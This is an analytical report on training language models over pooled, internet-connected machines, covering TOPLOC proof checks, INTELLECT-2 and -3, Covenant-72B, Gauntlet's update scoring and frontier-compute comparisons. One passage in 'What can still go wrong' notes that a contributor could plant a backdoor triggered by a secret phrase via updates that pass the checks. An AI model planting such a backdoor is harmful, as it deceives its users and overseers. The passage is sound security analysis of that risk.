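A dishonest contributor could save money by running a smaller model, rounding the parameters more coarsely or cutting answers short. Prime Intellect's main defence is a method called TOPLOC, which lets a validator confirm that a machine used the right model:

1. As it generates, the contributor's machine regularly records the largest values in the model's last layer, along with their positions.
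2. It encodes these values as a short proof, using a polynomial that passes through them, and submits the proof with the answer. *TOPLOC* (2025) gives the full procedure.
3. A validator runs the finished answer through the correct model. It can process all the tokens in parallel because they are already known, so checking is up to 100 times faster than generating.
4. The validator compares its own values with those in the proof and allows for small differences, since different GPUs round differently.

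Making the proofs slowed generation by only about 1%. Validators checked a random sample of the answers. Contributors didn't know which answers would be checked, so they had to be honest every time. A machine that failed a check was expelled and fined.

A dishonest contributor could still write the answer with a small model and then run the large one over it once to get a valid proof. Validators therefore checked the probability the large model assigned to each token. The large model assigns high probabilities to most of the tokens it generates, but text from a smaller model also contains a group of tokens that the large model rates as very unlikely. Validators also rejected answers that stopped at an implausible point. To prevent contributors from picking easy problems, the system chose each machine's problems using a calculation based on its address, the step number and how many answers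 it had already submitted.

These checks leave at least one gap. Contributors' machines also calculated the rewards, and the checks only require each reward to be within the permitted range. A contributor could apparently generate an answer honestly and then report it as correct when it was wrong. The validator could close the gap by recalculating the rewards, which would take little computation for mathematics but would mean running the tests again for programs.

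### Small gains over the base model

The table compares INTELLECT-2 with the model it started from.

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

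The average gain is half a point, and the model didn't learn to keep to the requested length. INTELLECT-2 is therefore good evidence that the system works, but it does little to show that the system can produce a much better model. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so there was less room for improvement.

No matching run was done in a cluster, so it is unclear whether scattering the machines did any harm. Other problems seem more likely to have limited the model's performance. In preliminary experiments, every model eventually collapsed during training, and QwQ-32B was less stable than a similar model without previous reinforcement learning.

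### Back to a single cluster

INTELLECT-3, which Prime Intellect released in November 2025, was a larger project. The company started from GLM-4.5-Air, a mixture-of-experts base model with 106 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai. It trained the model first on example answers and then with asynchronous reinforcement learning, all within one cluster of 512 H200 GPUs. During reinforcement learning, 352 GPUs generated answers and 128 trained the model. INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8 on AIME 2024 and 69.3 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 84.6 and 61.5 for the version Z.ai made from the same base.

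Prime Intellect's release post, *INTELLECT-3* (2025), says the training was asynchronous because, in long tasks with many actions, a synchronous system would always be waiting for the slowest attempt. Neither the post nor the technical report explains why a single cluster was used.

The links would have been fast enough for a scattered run. At 16 bits per parameter, INTELLECT-3 is 212 gigabytes, which would take 48 minutes to send at INTELLECT-2's speed. Steps took 25 minutes, so the broadcast would have added about two steps of lag, well within the limit of eight. But each contributor would have needed at least nine 24-gigabyte gaming cards instead of three or four. A cluster also delivers new parameters almost immediately. INTELLECT-3's machines paused in the middle of an answer, loaded the new model and resumed. Without this technique, each step would have taken more than twice as long.

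Epoch AI sees INTELLECT-3 as preparation for larger runs on scattered machines. The run does show that the software can handle a larger model, but Prime Intellect chose to train on a cluster, which suggests that a cluster was more convenient even for a company that had built a working alternative.

### Scattered runs since then

In 2026, Pluralis generated rollouts on ordinary Macs, one of them an employee's MacBook, and trained the model on a single B200 on another continent. The model learned to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers, and its score on questions it hadn't trained on rose from 29% to 63%. This gain is much larger than INTELLECT-2's, but it was on one narrow task. The result suggests that a small group could adapt a model to its own needs without renting many data-centre chips.

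Covenant AI's Grail system pays contributors to generate rollouts and checks their work. The first version trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a live network, according to Templar Research's *grail-v0*. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap* reports that a researcher at the company argues reinforcement learning is harder to decentralise than pretraining because it requires coordinating two kinds of machine instead of one. That is a fair point about the software, but rollouts are still far smaller than gradients.

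Sending out the model remains the main network problem. In an example from Wei (2026), the transfer takes 1.3 seconds inside a cluster and 128 seconds over a 1 Gbps internet link, while the machines need only 45 seconds to generate their answers. These figures match a model with just 8 billion parameters.

*AuroraRL* (2026) sends only the changes to the parameters. This might work because an update can leave most stored values unchanged. INTELLECT-2, for example, used a learning rate of 0.0000003, and optimisers like Adam move a parameter by roughly the learning rate in each update. Near 0.01, the 16-bit numbers used for generation are about 0.00006 apart, so one update changes the stored value of only about one such parameter in 200. Smaller parameters change more often. *AuroraRL* also gives each machine a time limit for its tasks. If a machine doesn't finish in time, another takes over,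 and the rest don't have to stop.

### Does more reinforcement learning favour pools?

Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation to take up a larger share of compute as tasks get harder, because the trainer can use only groups of attempts that contain both right and wrong answers. If a model solves a problem 25% of the time, 99% of groups of 16 attempts are usable. If it succeeds only 1% of the time, about 15% are, so the machines have to generate almost seven groups for each usable one. Jaghouar and colleagues conclude that scattered machines could help train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Will Brown of Prime Intellect says in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* that reinforcement learning takes most of the compute in large projects that refine an existing model.

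The argument is right about generation, but generation is only part of the work. If reinforcement learning made up half of a model's total training compute, and generation made up 80% of that half, scattered machines could do 40% of the total. The trainer also has to grow with the pool. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, a pool with 100,000 H100-equivalents generating answers would need about 22,000 more for training, enough to fill a large data centre. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest splitting up the training too, either with DiLoCo or by merging models trained on different subjects, but they leave open whether merging works for reasoning.

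Model size is another obstacle. At 8 bits per parameter, a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, so a typical home connection would need more than ten hours to download each new version. If each training step takes 25 minutes, the downloaded version would be 25 steps out of date, three times INTELLECT-3's limit. Sending only the changes between versions could reduce the lag to a tolerable level.

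Running the model would still be a problem. Just holding it in memory takes 28 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each, and every token has to pass through all of them before the next one can start. If each card is in a different home and each hop takes 30 milliseconds, a token takes 0.84 seconds and an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 2.3 hours. An answer of 65,536 tokens, INTELLECT-3's maximum, would take 15 hours. The cards could stay busy by working on many answers at once, but the answers would be badly out of date when they arrived. Epoch AI notes that Prime Intellect split models across machines in this way for SYNTHETIC-2, but that was to produce training data, which doesn't become stale while a model is learning. For reinforcement learning on very large models, contributors would realistically need servers with several data-centre chips.

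Many newer tasks also need an environment, such as a computer on which the model can edit files and run programs. INTELLECT-3 used more than 4,000 isolated environments at once for programming problems alone, and its software-engineering tasks allowed up to 200 actions each. A delay of 100 milliseconds per action would add at most 20 seconds to such a task, so distance matters less than cost and trust. Brown describes the cost of simulating realistic systems as the bottleneck in many cases. If the environments run on contributors' machines, a proof that the right model wrote an answer doesn't show that a test result or a web page was genuine. The organiser can run the environments centrally instead, but then has to pay for them.

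Reinforcement learning needs a capable model to start from. Both INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3 began with models that Chinese companies had trained and released for free. Brukhman expects such releases to stop, in which case pools would have to pretrain their own base models over slow links.

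## What pretraining over the internet has achieved so far

The largest base model that a pool has pretrained so far is Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI published in March 2026. It has 72.7 billion parameters, and training it took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. It performs roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. The table compares the run with four others, including Orion-100B, a two-day test by Macrocosmos AI.

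| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B | Orion-100B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2024 | 2025 | 2025–26 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72.7 billion | 8.6 billion | 100 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²² | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Workers at once | up to 14 | – | up to 20 | about 60 outside machines | 48 machines sharing 3 copies |
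| Hardware of each | eight H100s | – | eight B200s or more | GPU with 24 GB or more | one A100 |
| Link speed, down/up | – | – | 500/110 Mbps (reported) | at least 200 Mbps down | 1,322/856 Mbps (median) |
| Time spent computing | 82% | – | 94.5% (reported) | under 50% | 82% |
| Who could join | approved participants | approved participants | anyone with the hardware | anyone with the hardware | nobody else |

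For Pluralis-8B, the time spent computing is the share of time that GPUs in the middle stages were busy. For the other runs, it is the time workers did not spend on exchanges, a more lenient measure.

### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience

Prime Intellect approved every participant in INTELLECT-1. At its peak, the run had 14 workers with a total of 112 H100s. An average exchange took 8.3 minutes according to Lidin and colleagues and 7 minutes according to Epoch AI, so the workers spent 82 to 84% of their time computing.

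INTELLECT-1 was a weak model. It scored 32.7% on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%. Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained in a cluster with 40% more compute, scored 41.7%. It also did better on the six other tests that Lidin and colleagues ran, though sometimes only slightly. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1's overall ability as close to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which was trained at around the same time with a similar amount of compute. That suggests pooling compute did little harm, although a model built for programming is an easy one to match on general ability.

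Nous Research trained Consilience with the DeMo optimiser, using nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. Yet Consilience did worse than INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests, and its MMLU score of 24.2% is no better than guessing. Part of the reason may be that its training text included many languages (from FineWeb-2) and program code (from The Stack v2), while the tests are in English and contain no programming.

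Lidin and colleagues called Consilience "ongoing" in early 2026 and tested the checkpoint from its first run, so its developers may have planned further training. In August 2026, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, which describes a later model, still listed the same scores for Consilience. These comparisons give no sign that a better version had replaced it.

### How Covenant-72B was trained

The TAO Daily, a news site for followers of the Bittensor network, reported the launch of the Covenant72B pretraining run in mid-September 2025. Its article *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* reported the run's completion by 9 February 2026.

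Each worker trained a full copy of the model with SparseLoCo, which combines infrequent exchanges with sparse 2-bit updates. In every round, a worker took 30 inner steps within a fixed 20-minute window. Each step used 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so a worker processed 11.8 million tokens per round. The organisers then merged the updates from up to 20 workers.

On average, 24.4 workers submitted an update in each round, and 16.9 of these updates went into the model. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants over the whole run. They call this a lower bound because a blockchain identity can pass from one owner to another. But one owner may have held several identities, which would make the true number smaller.

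Pooling saved a lot of time. At the pace above, a single worker would need three and a half years to process 1.1 trillion tokens, while the run's 6,190 rounds add up to about three months.

The organisers still had to adjust the training settings during the run. Fewer workers took part than planned, so around step 80,000 the organisers held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps to leave time for all the text. Around step 110,000 the loss stopped improving, and they cut the size of the outer step from 1 to 0.65. A company with its own cluster knows how many chips it will have next month and can plan its schedule around that.

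The number of training tokens is slightly uncertain. If every contributor (16.9 on average) completed 30 full steps in every round, the run processed 1.23 trillion tokens and used 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That token count is closer to the 1.2 trillion in the TAO Daily's report than to Covenant AI's own figure of 1.1 trillion.

### How busy the chips were

The 94.5% figure is 20 minutes of computation divided by a round of 20 minutes and 70 seconds. It overstates how much of the hardware's capacity went into training the model.

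By the six-operations rule, each worker carried out about 5.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in a 20-minute window, or 4.3 × 10¹⁵ per second. Eight B200s have a theoretical maximum of 1.8 × 10¹⁶ per second at 16-bit precision, so they ran at about 24% of that maximum. Sarfi and colleagues treat 40% as a reasonable rate in their simulations. Some workers may have finished early and waited, because the window had a fixed length.

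The spare workers also used capacity. Nearly a third of the updates that workers submitted never reached the model.

Epoch AI put the effective speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in December 2025. At that speed, the run would have taken about six days. Seventeen workers at the pace above reach 7 × 10¹⁶, less than a tenth as much. Epoch AI's figure is close to the combined theoretical maximum of all the chips in the network, if we count each B200 at 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, as Sarfi and colleagues do.

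### The 70-second exchange

The 70 seconds that Lidin and colleagues report for a whole exchange look far too short. At 500 megabits per second, a worker would need more than eight minutes just to download about 16 other updates.

According to Sarfi and colleagues, the number was the average in a test with a 70-billion-parameter model and 20 workers, measured on one machine whose connection never exceeded 500 Mb/s down and 110 Mb/s up. They also report 12 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model, which used 15 workers according to Lidin and colleagues. The next table shows calculated times for both exchanges with Covenant-72B's compression, assuming the downloads follow the upload.

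| Model | Reported | At 500/110 megabits per second | At 500/110 megabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 workers | 12 seconds | 65 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 70 billion parameters, 20 workers | 70 seconds | 12 minutes | 90 seconds |

The reported times fit megabytes far better in both cases. If the larger model's upload overlapped with the downloads, its 90 seconds would fall to 73. The simplest explanation is therefore that someone wrote megabits instead of megabytes, although neither paper says so. Alternatively, much of the transfer may have happened before the 20-minute window closed, as workers that finished early uploaded their updates and others began to fetch them.

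If the limits were in megabytes, the test machine had a connection of up to 4 Gbps, which is normal in a data centre but rare in a home. The 94.5% figure would still be correct, but the run would be weaker evidence about training over slow links. If the limits were in megabits and communication did not overlap with computation, exchanges took about 11 minutes and workers spent only about 65% of their time computing.

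At 21 minutes each, 6,190 rounds would take 91 days, but up to 146 days passed between the reports of the launch and of the completion. That allows an average of up to 34 minutes per round. Exchanges of 11 minutes would explain most of the difference, but so would a few weeks of outages and restarts, and the dates alone can't distinguish between the two.

### A model by the standards of 2023

Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B alongside two models of similar size trained in clusters. K2, from the open research project LLM360, has 65 billion parameters. The last column shows the average score on all seven tests, which cover science questions, common sense and general knowledge.

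| Model | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 70.3 | 57.7 |
| Consilience | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 63.7 | 49.0 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 80.6 | 69.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 82.9 | 69.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 84.3 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B matches K2 with slightly less compute and comes within two points of Llama 2 70B with little more than half as much compute. The organisers had reason to expect this, since Templar Research's *Checkpoint One* had already compared an early checkpoint with K2 at similar stages of training and found the model "on target".

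The models learned from different text, so comparing their scores can't establish whether training over the internet reduced quality. Nearly all of Covenant-72B's text came from DCLM, a collection of web pages published in 2024, a year after Llama 2. Better text could easily hide a loss of quality from infrequent exchanges and compression. The lead on MMLU also depends on the final phase of training, in which the organisers switched to 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text, about a quarter of it instructions and answers. This phase was just over 1% of the run and raised the MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1. Before it, Covenant-72B was behind both K2 and Llama 2 70B. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, and attribute the model's lower scores on other tests to differences in data and training recipes.

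The chat version's results are more mixed. It follows precise instructions much better than K2's chat model (64.7 against 45.5 on IFEval) and does better on MATH, a set of competition problems (26.3 against 19.1). But it is well behind on school mathematics (63.9 against 79.0) and on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (55.0 against 69.8).

None of this is close to what people expected of an open model in 2026. Clark writes that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but calls it a bit old-fashioned now. INTELLECT-3, released four months earlier, scored 90.8 on AIME 2024, a much harder mathematics competition than the problems in MATH, and can write answers of up to 65,536 tokens. Covenant AI trained its chat model on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens and deliberately left out examples of long reasoning. Further training could narrow this gap, since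 INTELLECT-3 owes much of its ability to reinforcement learning. But Covenant-72B's base model was trained with only a seventh of the compute that DeepSeek-V3 had received in 2024.

### Checking the work of strangers

Anyone with eight B200s could join the run without asking permission, so the organisers needed a way to recognise bad updates. A validator can check a rollout in reinforcement learning by running the finished text through the model once. To check a pretraining update in the same way, it would have to repeat 20 minutes of work on eight B200s. Covenant AI's system, Gauntlet, therefore measures how useful an update is and doesn't try to prove how the worker made it. A round goes like this:

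1. Each worker uploads its update to its own folder at the cloud company Cloudflare and posts the credentials for reading it on the Bittensor blockchain.
2. The validator runs quick checks on every worker, for example whether its copy of the model is in step with the shared one.
3. For a sample of workers, the validator applies each update to the model and measures the loss on a little text before and after.
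4. It does this for text it had assigned to that worker and for other text chosen at random.
5. The results feed into a lasting rating of each worker, similar to the ratings of chess players, because a single measurement on a little text is very noisy.
6. The validator selects the updates of up to 20 workers with high scores. All workers download these updates and merge them.

The main score is simple:

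loss score = loss before the update − loss after the update

The comparison in step 4 is meant to catch copying. Suppose worker A trains on its assigned text, and its update lowers the loss by 0.003 on that text and by 0.002 on random text. A model usually improves most on text it has just seen, so A's update looks honest. Worker B then submits a copy of A's update. The copy lowers the loss on B's assigned text by only about 0.002, the same as on random text, because A didn't train on B's text. B gets a negative score whenever the loss falls more on the random text, which would happen by chance in about half of all checks, so B's rating should soon fall below that of honest workers. The method works less well when two workers' assignments overlap, which Gauntlet allows.

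Gauntlet also limits how far one update can move the model. If 19 updates have length 1 and one has length 100, the longest largely determines a plain average. Gauntlet scales each update relative to the median length, so the longest counts about as much as any other.

Workers earn Bittensor's tokens according to their scores. Covenant AI kept more workers active than it needed so that another could take over at once when one left. This made the run robust, and it also meant many participants competed for a limited number of places.

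Competing was expensive. Cruz estimates in *Orion-100B* that renting eight B200s cost about $50 an hour in mid-2026, or $109,000 for 91 days. For an average of 24.4 active workers, the total would be about $2.7 million. Cruz, whose company is a rival, objects that hardly anyone can join a run with such requirements, however open the protocol is. Covenant-72B is good evidence that strangers with data-centre hardware can train a model together, but it involved few people who might lend a home computer.

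### What can still go wrong

An attacker could try to plant a hidden behaviour in the model, such as a harmful response to a secret phrase. If the attacker's update also lowers the loss on ordinary text, it would probably pass Gauntlet's checks. Scaling would limit each update to about one-twentieth of the merge, but an attacker could submit such updates in every round or run several workers. Lidin and colleagues don't report any tests against this kind of attack.

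In June 2025, Macrocosmos AI let anyone help train a 15-billion-parameter model on its training system, IOTA. Cruz reports that IOTA collapsed almost immediately under overload and attacks. The company then spent most of a year on a model one-tenth the size. It rented every machine for Orion-100B itself, but plans to let outsiders into later runs.

A permissionless run can also depend on a few central parties. Covenant-72B needed Cloudflare to store and deliver every update, a validator to choose which updates to use, and Bittensor to pay the workers, and Bittensor turned out to be the weak point.

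Covenant AI left the network in April 2026, about two months after pretraining had ended. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of cutting off payments. The Block reports that Dare also accused Steeves of removing the team's power to moderate its own community channels, retiring its infrastructure without consent, and timing large token sales to put pressure on the company. The TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* says Covenant AI "dumped $10 million on the community" as it left. Dare and Steeves had previously co-written the paper that introduced Gauntlet.

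The dispute did not damage the model, which was already finished. If the dispute had broken out in December, it could have ended every worker's pay in the middle of the run. Steeves responded with a plan to tie ownership of a project on Bittensor to tokens that its team has locked up, so that investors would see well in advance if the team was preparing to leave. The plan would protect investors more than it would protect a project from the network's founder. Dare said that Covenant AI would continue its work elsewhere and announce new projects.

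### Since Covenant-72B

As of December 2026, no pooled pretraining run appears to have used more compute than Covenant-72B. Runs on smaller machines have used far less. Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues describe, used about a fifteenth as much as Covenant-72B. CrowdGPT, from December 2026, is an attempt to train on household computers.

Steeves rebuilt Covenant AI's old part of the network under the name Teutonic and, according to the TAO Daily, promised a model with 1 trillion parameters. The first result, Teutonic-I, has 8.6 billion parameters and came out of a 70-day contest in the summer of 2026. Participants took the current best model, trained it further however they liked, and submitted the result. A submission that predicted a sample of text better than the current best by a statistically clear margin became the new starting point for everyone.

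Dendrite Holdings reports that Teutonic-I beat Covenant-72B on 10 of 11 tests with less than an eighth of the parameters. Teutonic-I scored 75.3 on MMLU, compared with 67.1 for Covenant-72B, and 39.4 on a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 20.8. These scores are hard to interpret because participants chose their own training text, and nobody has documented what it was or whether it contained the test questions. The total compute is also unknown.

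Slow connections barely affect the contest, because participants exchange only finished models of about 17 gigabytes. But the contest doesn't combine their work. Each improvement had to come from a single participant's machines, and only 203 of 2,163 challenges succeeded, so the computation behind the other 91% did nothing for the model. This approach might suit small models, for which one participant can make visible progress in a few hours, but a trillion-parameter model would need participants who each own a large cluster.

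Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, and Cruz calls it the largest run of its kind, but it used only about one seven-hundredth as much compute. Macrocosmos AI split the model into 16 stages with one A100 each, ran three copies, and stopped after two days to save money. The machines trained at about 65% of the speed of a comparable cluster, which is impressive for a model split over the internet. But at 9,000 tokens per second, they would need nearly four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did, not counting the time for exchanges.

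Cruz also argues that this approach is cheaper, because 16 separately rented A100s cost $20 an hour and eight B200s cost $50. However, the eight B200s have 3.6 times as much computing power, so the A100s cost about 44% more for the same amount of arithmetic. Cruz expects larger savings from machines that cloud providers rent out at discounts of up to 90% but can take back at short notice. Such discounts would more than make up the difference, but Orion-100B didn't use any of these machines.

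## Whether a pool could gather frontier-scale compute

Covenant-72B, the largest pooled pretraining run so far, merged the work of about 17 servers at a time, while a frontier run takes thousands. Epoch AI judges that pools won't assemble that many servers this decade, based on a short calculation published in December 2025. A year later, both the pools' growth and the size of a frontier run look different.

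### Epoch AI's calculation

Epoch AI reasons as follows:

1. The largest active pool, Covenant AI's, trains at about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A frontier data centre such as Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta manages about 3 × 10²⁰, some 300 times as much.
2. Pooled runs have grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier runs have recently grown about 5-fold a year.
3. If both trends continued, pools would catch up in five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.
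4. The trend can only continue if pools find the chips. Folding@home peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. In 100 days, a pool that fast could complete a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar in scale to GPT-4's.
5. A pool with equipment worth as much as Bitcoin's could complete a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.
6. The world has about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, and the largest data centres hold less than 2% of them each. The chips exist, but a pool can reach only a fraction of them.

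The speeds in the first step aren't comparable, because Covenant AI's figure is close to its chips' theoretical maximum, while the figure for Atlanta assumes 30% of the maximum for the chips there. Covenant-72B's workers sustained 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which makes the gap closer to a factor of 4,000.

The Folding@home comparison also generously assumes that volunteers keep up their peak effort for 100 days and that splitting the work loses no efficiency. Epoch AI estimates a sixfold penalty for splitting training among 10,000 workers. With that penalty, the run would be equivalent to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what DeepSeek-V3 took in 2024.

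Epoch AI concludes from the two comparisons that pooled runs could use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as they do now, and that their rapid growth could last three to six years. But at 20-fold growth a year, they would reach those limits in 1.3 to 2.8 years. Three to six years would be correct for 4-fold annual growth, which is the rate at which pools gain on the frontier. Even a pool as large as Bitcoin would therefore run out of new chips to add well before 2031, which makes Epoch AI's conclusion stronger than its own figures suggest.

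### Growth since 2024

The 20-fold trend starts from a very small run, 600,000 times smaller than the largest of 2025. A run of that size takes at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single H100 can do in under an hour. Rapid growth from that level mostly required someone to attempt larger runs.

Recent runs are a better guide. INTELLECT-1 used 6 × 10²² FLOP in late 2024, and Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10²³ by early 2026. That 8-fold increase in about 15 months works out to roughly 5-fold a year, the same rate Epoch AI gives for the frontier. No pool appears to have used more compute than Covenant-72B since, which lowers average growth over the two years to December 2026 to 2.8-fold a year. If pools had grown 20-fold a year since INTELLECT-1, the largest run would now have used 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 50 times as much as Covenant-72B.

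### What a frontier run takes in 2026

The compute used in the largest single training run may also be growing more slowly than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest run known in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Another year of 5-fold growth would have taken the frontier to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

But in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and in many cases considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning.

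The word "most" allows for exceptions, and in a reply to that post Vladimir Nesov argues that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. Nesov assumes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5 and expects about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the company's next large pretraining run. These are guesses based on prices and hardware. A reasonable range for a frontier run in 2026 is therefore 1 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 210 to 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

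The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan goes further, and thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even with no limit on the pace of its research. In that case, the size of run that pools would have to match would stop growing.

The time to catch up is

years = ln(gap) / ln(pools' yearly growth / frontier's yearly growth)

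| Assumption | Gap | Pools' growth | Frontier's growth | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's trends and result | about 2,000 | 20 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Covenant-72B against Grok 4, same trends | 1,000 | 20 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Same gap, pools' growth from late 2024 to early 2026 | 1,000 | 5 | 5 | never |
| Frontier stays at 10²⁶, same growth in pools | 210 | 5 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Frontier stays at 10²⁶, pools' growth over the last two years | 210 | 2.8 | 1 | 5.2 |

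The first row uses the gap implied by Epoch AI's answer. Using the gap of 300 from Epoch AI's comparison of speeds would give only 4.1 years.

In the fourth row, pools reach 10²⁶ FLOP around the middle of 2029, if they make up for the months since Covenant-72B without a new record. In the last row, they get there in early 2032. So it is no longer safe to rule out a pool matching the compute of a frontier run this decade, though it is much less likely to produce an equally capable model.

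### Why equal compute would not give an equal model

A frontier run can stay the same size because developers keep getting more from each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a pool that used 10²⁶ FLOP with year-old methods would do about as well as a leading laboratory that used 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

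Progress may have sped up since that estimate. The AI evaluator METR studied how well OpenAI's base models predict the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

Pools can copy whatever the laboratories and open projects publish. For example, Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, has published a mixture-of-experts design. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that this design needs 6.7 times less compute than Marin's earlier dense design in theory, and 3.6 times less on the chips the project used.

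This improvement is awkward to use over slow links, however, because a mixture of experts reduces arithmetic but not traffic. Training DeepSeek-V3 this way would mean sending 18 times as many numbers per arithmetic operation as training a dense model. Covenant-72B was dense. A pool could therefore fall behind in algorithms even if the laboratories published everything.

Reinforcement learning widens the gap further. 机器之心, citing Kaplan's article, reports that the base model of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than the base model of OpenAI's o3, but GPT-4.5 scores 137 on Anthropic's index of general capability and o3 scores 149. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of different environments, each of which someone has to build and check. A pool with enough compute would still need an equivalent collection of environments.

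The published size of a final training run also leaves out most of the compute used to develop the model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 19,500 H100-equivalents for 100 days, so a pool that matched it would match only about 2% of OpenAI's research capacity.

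Staff may be the easiest shortage to overcome. Marin has ten full-time employees. The start-up Mirendil says that one researcher, with AI agents writing over 99% of the code, took three and a half months to produce a programming model with between 100 and 500 billion parameters. 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), a Chinese report, puts the cost at less than $10 million, including the agents, data processing and experiments. In one narrow test, which Mirendil ran itself, the model came second to Kimi K3 at predicting unfamiliar code among the strong open models the company chose for comparison. A small team with $10 million doesn't need a pool, but if small teams can do this, a pool could too.

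### How many machines it would take

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 19,500 H100-equivalents, only about 0.1% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The chip count assumes that chips reach 30% of their rated speed, as Epoch AI assumes for frontier sites. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second.

A pool would need far more. Using the pace of Covenant-72B's workers, each with eight B200s:

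1. One worker does 4.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 3.7 × 10²² in 100 days.
2. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 2,700 workers.
3. Splitting a run among so many workers wastes compute. By Epoch AI's rule, which adds a factor of 1.5 for every eightfold increase in workers, it would take about 18,000 workers to make up for the waste.
4. Those workers have 146,000 B200s, or 330,000 H100-equivalents. xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre has about 300,000.

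At $50 an hour for eight B200s, the mid-2026 price that Cruz gives, 100 days would cost $2.2 billion. A customer who rented one cluster at the same price would pay about $130 million if the chips reached 30% of their 8-bit maximum, or $320 million if they were as slow as Covenant-72B's.

The third step is the least certain, but the comparison shows that a frontier-scale pool is much more plausible as an alliance of ten data-centre operators than as a group of thousands. If ten members each trained on one large cluster, the same rule would give a penalty of 1.6, and the pool would need 34,000 B200s, costing about $500 million.

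Even a pool of ten operators would have to justify the trouble when one donor can provide the machines for a large training run. In August 2026, Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation donated the machines, according to *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) by Open Athena, the non-profit that hosts Marin. Open Athena expected pretraining to end on 1 December.

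The Chinese business site 虎嗅, in *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), puts the planned compute at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly six times what Covenant-72B used. The hardware is 11 Nvidia GB200 NVL72 racks, with 792 chips in total. At Epoch AI's price of $3 million per rack, the racks would cost $33 million to buy.

### What spare chips can earn elsewhere

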